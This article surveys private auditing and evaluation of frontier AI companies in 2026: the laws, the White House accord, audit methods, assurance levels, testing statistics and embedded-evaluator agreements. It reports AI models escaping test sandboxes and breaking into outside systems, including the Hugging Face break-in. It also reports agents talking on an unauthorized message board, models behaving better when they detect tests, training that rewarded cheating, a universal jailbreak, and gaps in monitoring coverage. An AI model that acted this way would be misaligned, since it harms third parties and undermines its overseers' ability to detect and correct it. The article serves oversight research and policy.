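# Private third-party oversight of commercially deployed AI without binding regulation

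## What private oversight of AI is and what the law leaves to it

In private oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), organizations that are part of neither the government nor an AI company check that company and its systems. Some test what a model can do. Others inspect a company's safety practices, certify that a product meets a written standard, or insure against the damage it may cause. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are the hardest to oversee. A handful of companies build these models and deploy them, meaning they make them available to customers or their own staff.

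Buyers cannot do this checking themselves. A hospital that pays for a model can try it out and read what its maker publishes, but it cannot see how the model behaves with its safeguards switched off, what went wrong in testing, or how the company's own staff use newer models that are not yet on sale. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some of this confidential, since an exact account of how testers got past a safeguard would help others do the same. They may also have worse reasons, such as avoiding embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies.

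Bystanders are in an even weaker position. By late September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other parties' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. The owners of the systems Claude entered had not agreed to any test and could not have protected themselves by being careful customers.

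Expert evaluators can also be unable to verify a company's claims. OpenAI released its model GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models with their makers' permission, rated it the most capable in the world on individual hacking tasks. OpenAI planned for the model to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users and accept them only from people the company had vetted. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses all such refusals. OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the problem and that its own red-teaming campaigns (organized attempts to break the safeguards) confirmed this. AISI could not run the tests needed to verify the final version.

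Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) recounts the episode and objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked, and that OpenAI had no duty to act on AISI's findings even if further tests had gone badly. It does not conclude that the model was dangerous. The repair may have held, and OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. A private tester with the same access would have faced the same limits as AISI.

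### Who the overseers are

"Private overseer" covers several roles that people often lump together. An *evaluator* tests models or examines risk and reports the findings, with or without a fixed standard. An *auditor* checks a company's claims or practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. If a model might help someone break into computer networks, an evaluator would test whether it can break into a practice network. An auditor would check internal records to see whether, before each release, the company ran the tests promised in its safety policy.

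Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, founded the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent auditing. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law, discuss the institute's case for examining whole organizations instead of individual models. One attraction of this approach is that a company's habits carry over from release to release, while a buyer can learn little about the next model from a clean test result for the current one.

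A *certifier* states that a system or company met a written standard at a given time. An *insurer* promises to pay for certain losses and investigates the company beforehand to decide what to charge and which losses to exclude. A *standards body* writes the criteria that certifiers need, but does not check systems or companies itself.

| Body | What it examines | What it issues | What it can withhold |
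|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | A model's abilities and safeguards, or the risks of using it | A report of findings | Its participation, and the use of its name |
| Auditor | A company's claims or practices | An opinion on whether they meet the criteria | A favorable opinion |
| Certifier | A system or company at one point in time | A certificate | The certificate or its renewal |
| Insurer | The likelihood and size of a customer's losses | A policy with a price and exclusions | Some or all of the cover |
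| Standards body | No particular company | A written standard | Nothing from any one company |

Checks also differ in who carries them out. In a first-party check, the company examines itself. In a second-party check, someone with an interest in the deal, typically a customer, examines the company. In a third-party check, a body independent of both buyer and seller does so.

AI companies' practices do not always fit these categories. OpenAI describes the red-teaming campaigns for GPT-5.5 as external, but the campaigns were its own and the public learned the result from OpenAI, so they are closer to a first-party check regardless of who carried out the attacks. Insurers are also hard to classify because they are outsiders but, much like customers, have their own money at stake. A third party that depends on the company for its fee and its access may be formally independent but not independent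 in practice.

### What binding law requires

Several laws now put duties on frontier AI companies, but none of the laws and orders below requires a company to be audited by an independent private body.

The European Union's AI Act comes nearest. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. This is a real power to examine models from outside, but it belongs to the Commission, which decides when to use it.

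Under the Act, the maker of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must test the model, including by attacking it, and may use its own staff, outsiders or both. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also commits signatories to independent external evaluation of such models, with exceptions, such as when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts escapes from test environments beyond the law's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

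California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly a disclosure law. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing the risks, but the law does not require it to involve any.

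New York's RAISE Act, whose duties begin in January 2027, is much like SB 53 but sets a tighter deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires audits. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its published framework breaks the law, but the statute doesn't require anyone outside the company to check. An Illinois bill that AVERI endorsed in April 2026 would, according to Transformer, build on the two laws by adding verification that companies comply with their own safety policies. Some legislators would go further and license private verifiers.

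The main federal instrument is an executive order that relies on cooperation. President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office. On 2 June 2026 he signed a new one, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which sets up a voluntary government review of "covered frontier models" before their release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes this as a full circle in 17 months. The order assigns the review to the government rather than a private auditor, envisages government access up to 30 days before release, and disclaims any licensing requirement.

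Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration showed that it could compel a company. The Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounts these events and concludes that the United States has a licensing system in practice, even though the order disclaims one. That seems a fair reading of what happened to Anthropic. But it does little for private overseers, because only the government can use export controls. An evaluator with an alarming result can warn the Commerce Department but cannot make it act.

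In early August the large AI companies met officials at the White House to clear up the confusion, and the meeting produced a new voluntary framework. The administration kept the framework private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), so an overseer that has not seen its terms cannot hold a company to them. Smaller AI companies objected, but the administration was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

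### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The federal government has only asked frontier companies to promise outside audits. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not just for machines far beyond human ability. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI (now part of his company SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

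The signing followed months of reports about AI agents hacking other companies' systems. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives a nearly complete account of the text. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

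- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
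- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and sees to it that the company acts on them.

Only the external auditor or evaluator is a third-party check. Board committees can be independent of management, but directors answer to the company and its shareholders.

The external layer, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), has an outsider assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended." The company decides what is intended, so a weak safeguard that works as designed would pass. The outsider can be an evaluator instead of an auditor, so a company could meet the commitment with a report that measures it against no fixed criteria. The four layers don't specify who pays the outsider, what it may see, or whether the public may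 read its findings.

Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, and sets no penalty, such as a fine or loss of license, for a signatory that skips a layer. The signatories did accept that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump also said that he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but he didn't name any members.

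Trump had set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on a schedule for the promises (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

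These dates make it easier to catch a company doing nothing, but the auditors have no deadline to finish, and the pledges remain voluntary. The order of the steps is also strange. An audit needs criteria, but a company may hire its auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. Perhaps this is only practical, since finding an auditor takes time, but it lets the company write the standards while it is already the auditor's client.

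A private overseer therefore has no legal right of access to a company that refuses it. Its contract with a company determines what it can see, and a few evaluators now work inside AI companies under such contracts. It can delay a sale if the customer requires its report before buying. Otherwise, it can publish what it knows, unless it has signed away that right, and the company can decide whether the bad publicity is reason enough to act.

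## How an outside audit of an AI company works

An auditor can check an AI company's promise only if tests and records could show that the company broke it, so a promise to "take safety seriously" is too vague to audit. An auditor could check a safety policy that promises to test, before every release, whether the new model can break into computer networks, and to hold the model back if its safeguards fail.

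*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out how such an audit should work. The paper has contributors from dozens of organizations and is mostly a plan. When it was written, evaluators were already doing parts of frontier AI auditing, but auditing in the paper's full sense did not exist. Some of its authors work for evaluators that would gain business if companies adopted the plan, but they have also tried to do this work and know where it goes wrong.

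### From claim to report

The company's own policy is the obvious source of audit criteria, but a weak policy is easy to satisfy, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply laws and good industry practice as well. They concede that the field has no accepted criteria detailed enough for this, so for now audits depend heavily on what the company has promised.

The two sides then sign a contract that sets which models, risks and period the audit covers. For the promise about network attacks, the scope depends heavily on what "release" means. If it covers only public launches, the auditor will never look at a model that the company gives only to its own engineers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected. They also recommend pre-registration, in which the auditor writes down its questions, measures and pass marks before seeing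 any results, so that it cannot fit the standard to the outcome.

Next the company gives the auditors access to its systems and files, often under strict conditions such as working on its premises, using its laptops and signing non-disclosure agreements. If the company withholds something without a good reason, the auditors should count that against it, as auditors in other fields do.

In the example, the auditor would rerun a sample of the company's hacking tests and compare the scores with the ones on file. It would also try to get past the safeguards itself. It would read the release checklist for each model, look for messages in which staff raised concerns, and interview the people involved. Interviews can show how a procedure works when a launch is close and the results look bad. Auditors also collect "written representations", signed statements in which managers vouch for certain facts.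 These are easy to get, but their reliability depends on the managers who sign them.

Then someone has to judge whether the company kept its promises. It might have run the promised tests before nine out of ten releases but used an outdated version before the tenth, and a checklist can't settle whether that counts. The company sees a draft of the report and can correct errors or supply missing context. It can also fix problems before the report comes out, which is good for safety but means the published version may show fewer problems than the auditor found.

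The audit report should state what the audit covered and anything it left out, how confident the auditor is, what the auditor concluded and why, and what fixes the auditor recommends. Under the proposal, directors and senior executives get the full report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

AEF-1, a first standard from a forum of third-party evaluators, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access for the job and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" in *The Launch of AVERI*, though some of his staff helped write it.

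### What each kind of access reveals

In the simplest form of access, which researchers call black-box access, auditors send the model requests and read its answers. This is enough to discover that a model will write working attack code when asked in a certain way. It is a much worse way to establish that no request will produce such code, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests.

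The results also depend on which version of the model the tester gets. If the public version refuses to attack a practice network, the tester can't tell whether it could have carried out the attack. A "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse, lets the tester check this and get an idea of what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an evaluator who can read it may catch a model underperforming on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, warns that evaluators could lose this evidence if competition pushes developers toward designs whose reasoning people cannot read. Researchers also disagree on what to call this access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts written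 reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues put it in the next category up. Two reports of "black-box testing" may therefore rest on different evidence.

Gray-box access gives the evaluator a partial view of the model's workings, which may include the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. These probabilities help the evaluator estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without waiting for one to appear. The evaluator may also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) to bring out abilities that ordinary requests do not.

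With white-box access, the evaluator can see and alter all of the model's internal activity. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) made an early case for this access, arguing that an evaluator should establish how a model behaves and why. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered models' internals and found dangerous abilities that queries had missed. White-box access is also the riskiest kind to give, because a careless or dishonest evaluator could help someone reconstruct part of the model or learn how to defeat its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can control most of this risk, for example by keeping the model on their own servers.

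The auditor needs to examine company records instead of the model to answer some questions. Training data indicate what dangerous material the model may have learned from. Test logs can reveal that a company published its best result instead of its typical one, and records of computing use can reveal a large training run that the company didn't disclose. An auditor can use meeting minutes, checklists and incident reports to work out who could have stopped a release and whether anyone tried.

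Evaluators also need time, and until recently they got little. According to Charnock and colleagues, the UK's AISI and Apollo Research, an evaluator known for its work on deceptive behavior in models, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Under the EU's code of practice, an appropriate period for most models is at least 20 business days. In a week, testers can run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that break.

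Companies have disrupted tests by updating models in the middle of an evaluation and by swapping in weaker versions without notice when their servers were overloaded, according to Brundage and colleagues. Even with more time for testing, the company may change the model so much before launch that the results describe a different product.

### How much 10,000 clean tests can prove

Querying has a limit that an auditor can calculate. Suppose it runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no failures. Call the true failure rate *p*. If the tests are independent, each one passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

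(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a product that handles 100 million conversations a day could fail 30,000 times a day.

The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the auditor can't tell from these tests. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the auditor would need to run 300 million tests without a failure.

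Small tests can still be useful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and argues that critics of safety tests often forget it also shows that small tests can catch more common failures. If a model fails 1% of the time, 299 prompts are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. They are less informative about rare failures. In Kaur's example, an auditor wants to know whether a model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, and sees no failures in 520 prompts. An auditor who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the worse one a 44% chance. For rare catastrophes, a single failure that testers can reproduce is more informative than a clean record, because it proves that the model can do the harmful thing.

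Skilled attackers can learn more about a model's safety from fewer attempts. In an example with invented numbers, Kaur describes a team that gets past the safeguards of an unsafe model nine times in ten and those of a safe model one time in ten. One failed attempt by that team is as informative as about 4,400 clean results from a fixed list of prompts on which an unsafe model fails once in 1,000. A real auditor would have to know how often its team succeeds against safe models, and a report that gives only the success rate against one model omits this.

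Auditors can also extrapolate from their tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful response. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew, so the researchers could forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This is a big improvement on counting failures. With 10,000 tests, auditors could forecast failures across up to 10 million conversations, or about two and a half hours of the product's traffic.

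Readers of a company's safety report often can't do even the simple calculation, because the company does not give the number of tests. *0% failures* could mean none in 20, which is compatible with a true failure rate of 14%, or none in 10,000. It could also be a small number rounded down. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines developers' published results and finds that some count repeated attempts at one task, while others count tasks. Neither number can simply be used as *n* in the formula.

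The formula holds only if the *n* tests are independent. An auditor who writes 50 questions and rewords each one 200 times has something closer to 50 independent tests than 10,000. The conversations must also resemble real use, including its languages, long sessions and hostile users. Graders must spot every failure, and customers must get the same model and safeguards that the auditor tested. If any of these conditions fails, the true rate can be higher than the bound even though the arithmetic is correct.

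### When a model recognizes the test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does with customers. Models are getting good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested whether 12 models could identify which transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The leading closed models did far better than chance. Four open-source models scored 0.78 to 0.81 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

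Models can also notice a test in the middle of a task, which is harder than sorting transcripts on request. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 remarked on being tested in roughly 9% of the transcripts from one evaluation. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) gave rates from 1–2% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% for some experimental models. He also reported that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers increased it. This finding matters more to an auditor than the rates do, because it suggests that some good behavior depends on the model believing it is being tested.

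Training can make test results even harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* discusses an OpenAI effort to train models not to scheme, that is, not to covertly pursue their own aims. The models schemed less afterwards, but they had also become more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognizing when they were being tested.

All these percentages are based only on what models write, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges this limitation.

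Suppose the model recognizes 9,000 of the 10,000 tests and behaves perfectly in those. The auditor can learn how the model treats customers only from the other 1,000, so the bound rises to 3 in 1,000, or 300,000 failures a day. If the model recognizes every test, there is no bound. The auditor can't correct for this because it doesn't know how many tests the model recognized.

Evaluators can try to make their tests more realistic. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the institute gathered records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to compare with its tests. The comparison helps establish whether the setting or the task reveals that a model is being tested. Evaluators can improve the setting, but the task is harder to disguise. Companies probably don't yet give models the kind of high-stakes work used in the tests, so such work is good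 evidence of a test.

Apollo Research (2026) concludes that evaluators need white-box access, since a deceptive model that recognizes tests could look harmless from outside. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its argument is sound. If a model's behavior in tests isn't a fair sample of its behavior elsewhere, the auditor needs other evidence. That evidence can come from the model's internals, or from training records and the company's incident reports, which an auditor can use without knowing what deception looks like inside a model.

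### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same favorable conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. A higher level means a more trustworthy audit, not a safer company, because auditors working at AAL-3 could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

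| Level | Access | Duration | Confidence | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents and interviews | Weeks to a few months | No glaring problems in one system, relying heavily on the company's word | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
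| AAL-2 (moderate) | Gray-box access; samples of training and test logs; incident records; interviews across departments | Months at least | Conclusions rest mainly on evidence that the auditor gathered | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Several years | Conclusions are very likely true, and most concealment would come to light | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties |
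| AAL-4 (very high) | All of the above, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Continuous | Conclusions hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

The big step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 look for mistakes and sloppiness, and assume that the company isn't deceiving them. At AAL-3 and AAL-4 they also look for deception. AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the company pay the auditor. AAL-4 was designed with international agreements in mind, such as one in which the United States and China would each need proof that the other was following shared safety rules.

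In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. Most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Among the few reviews that reached AAL-1, they cite the nonprofit evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. They admit that some other fields would not call AAL-1 work an audit. They wanted AAL-1 to become the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. A few companies have since given evaluators much deeper access than was usual in January, but an AAL-2 audit requires more than access.

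They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a company that sells a model to hundreds of millions of people. Staff time, delayed releases and the risk of leaks are probably more serious burdens.

### Why auditors look beyond the finished model

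Even a careful audit can lead to what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", which is drawing a conclusion about the whole company from a correct finding about one part of it. A frontier company runs many models at once, including cheaper versions, versions for particular customers, and internal research models. The auditor may be right that the best-known model is safe and never hear about a riskier one. Components that passed their own tests can also become dangerous together, as when a company gives a well-behaved chat model tools that let it act on its own for hours. The safeguards on a public product won't help if a thief copies the model from a badly guarded research server and runs it without them.

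Products also change after the audit. The company may add a web search tool or loosen a filter, and the product on sale is no longer the one that was tested. UK AISI has recommended testing when a model in training or in use overtakes the previous best, after major updates, and when outside advances make existing models more capable. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when the conditions they were based on change. At AAL-2, the auditor would also check that customers are getting the model it tested.

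Auditors have reason to examine training because tests of a finished model may not show how it came to behave as it does. If training rewarded a model for cheating and the model has since learned to hide it, the training records may be the best place to find out. Apollo Research proposes that outsiders review these records and publish only their conclusion, which would protect the developer's secrets. Apollo concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than outsiders can. But spotting how scheming develops takes a different skill, which an evaluator could build by working with several companies.

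### What outsiders could know about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that, according to OpenAI (2026), the company never intended to release, so pre-release testing by outsiders would not have covered it. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved, with its safeguards reduced for the test.

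OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the June alert, taken from OpenAI's longer technical report.

| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI saw or did | What the public could know |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and others going online without permission | Nothing |
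| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff decided not to stop the test | Nothing |
| 5 July | The company opened a security incident, made repairs and later resumed testing | Nothing |
| 16 July | Nobody had yet connected the break-in with OpenAI's models | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to an investigation, which made the connection | Nothing new |
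| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | Who did it, and a first outline of how |
| 28 July | OpenAI updated its account | The main model was an internal prototype |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | The warnings that it had missed |

OpenAI's staff had warnings for about seven weeks before the public had any. Not all of the warnings reached the right people. OpenAI concedes that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know the message board existed and didn't see the significance of the agents' communication. Even after the announcement, outsiders depended on the company for the basic facts. On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for OpenAI to explain what had happened.

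An audit of OpenAI's public products would probably have missed the danger and might have been reassuring. When OpenAI later tested a model with ChatGPT's setup and instructions, the tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold. The company's software for monitoring models' written reasoning covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but by then the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from its investigation. An auditor could have found the gap in coverage without white-box access by comparing a list of what the monitors covered with a list of what the company was running.

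OpenAI's later review found that, during one training run that contributed to the prototype, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and that the training had rewarded some of this. An outsider reviewing the training records at the time might have noticed.

An AAL-1 audit would almost certainly not have caught any of this, because it focuses on one system and relies on what the company tells the auditor. An AAL-2 auditor would have had a chance in June, because it could ask for incident records and interview staff in several departments. But it works from samples, so it would have had to come across the team that saw the activity in May. AAL-3 access would have given the best chance, because it includes a continuous view of internal safety communications. Even then, someone would have had to recognize the importance of a report that OpenAI's staff had underestimated.

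Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They read more than a thousand transcripts with the help of AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, starting on 7 July. The investigators did nearly all their work on that shorter period. On either account, the scope excluded the warning in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators could therefore explain in detail how the agents had behaved, but not why the company had failed to act on what its staff saw.

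The week after OpenAI's announcement, before this investigation was finished, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated for their root causes, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. With such a log, an auditor who arrived in June could have asked to see it, and the staff who handled the later alerts could have found out what their colleagues had already seen.

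## Evaluators working inside AI companies: their terms and findings

The three investigators who studied the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI, and the company chose the period they examined. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders a more lasting arrangement. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI development and asked every frontier company to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work temporarily inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff.

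*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how models are trained and how the finished models behave. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not its rivals agreed. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise.

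Evaluators had already seen internal material in 2025, when Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees for a review. But evaluators who rely on requests have to know what to ask for. In June 2026 nobody outside OpenAI could have asked about the message board that its agents were using, since even the leaders who handled the July incident hadn't heard of it. An evaluator with daily access to the company's internal messages might have come across it.

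Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) builds on the familiar argument against testing only finished models. Some risks depend on facts that testing the model cannot reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every system and how staff respond to alarms. Apollo therefore argues that outside testing is meaningful only with "employee-equivalent access."

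Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likens them to resident bank examiners. The comparison suits the daily work, because an examiner who is always in the building sees ordinary records and staff rather than only what the bank has prepared for visitors.

Bank examiners are a poor comparison for the legal position of embedded evaluators. A bank can't send its examiners home, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change. Gyges objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke, too few staff for the job, and social ties to AI company employees that compromise its independence. The point about authority is hard to dispute. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, which the public can tolerate because a regulator can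 act on them. An embedded evaluator can't order anything, and its main power is to tell people what it found. A company's right to redact those findings before publication therefore weakens an evaluator much more than confidentiality weakens a bank examiner.

### What each agreement allows

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff got company hardware, desks, and the use of internal tools on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes (2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Anthropic's other evaluators, who include the biosecurity nonprofit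 SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. Apollo Research published its own account of the terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms for METR and Goodfire.

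| Agreement | Staff and duration | Access | Who sets the questions | Redaction and delay | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people; Anthropic pledged "ongoing" access | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR, within the broad role that Amodei's pledge describes | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | METR |
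| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Selected models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring records; pre-approved staff | Four claims about subversion, listed in the agreement | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Apollo, in two reports |
| OpenAI and METR | Two assessments planned | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | OpenAI and METR agree on the run; METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI can redact confidential material and request a delay | METR |
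| OpenAI and Transluce | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their written reasoning; selected internal tests and transcripts | An agreed topic, OpenAI's own alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | OpenAI may ask to redact non-public material; no results on internal-only models | Transluce |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Interpretability researchers, working as an ongoing collaboration | Models' internal activity | An agreed goal of monitoring and debugging training | OpenAI can redact confidential material and request a delay | Goodfire, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

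Apollo's agreement defines "subversion" as a model covertly undermining its own or its successors' alignment or controls. Apollo is to assess whether training encouraged subversion, whether strong tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

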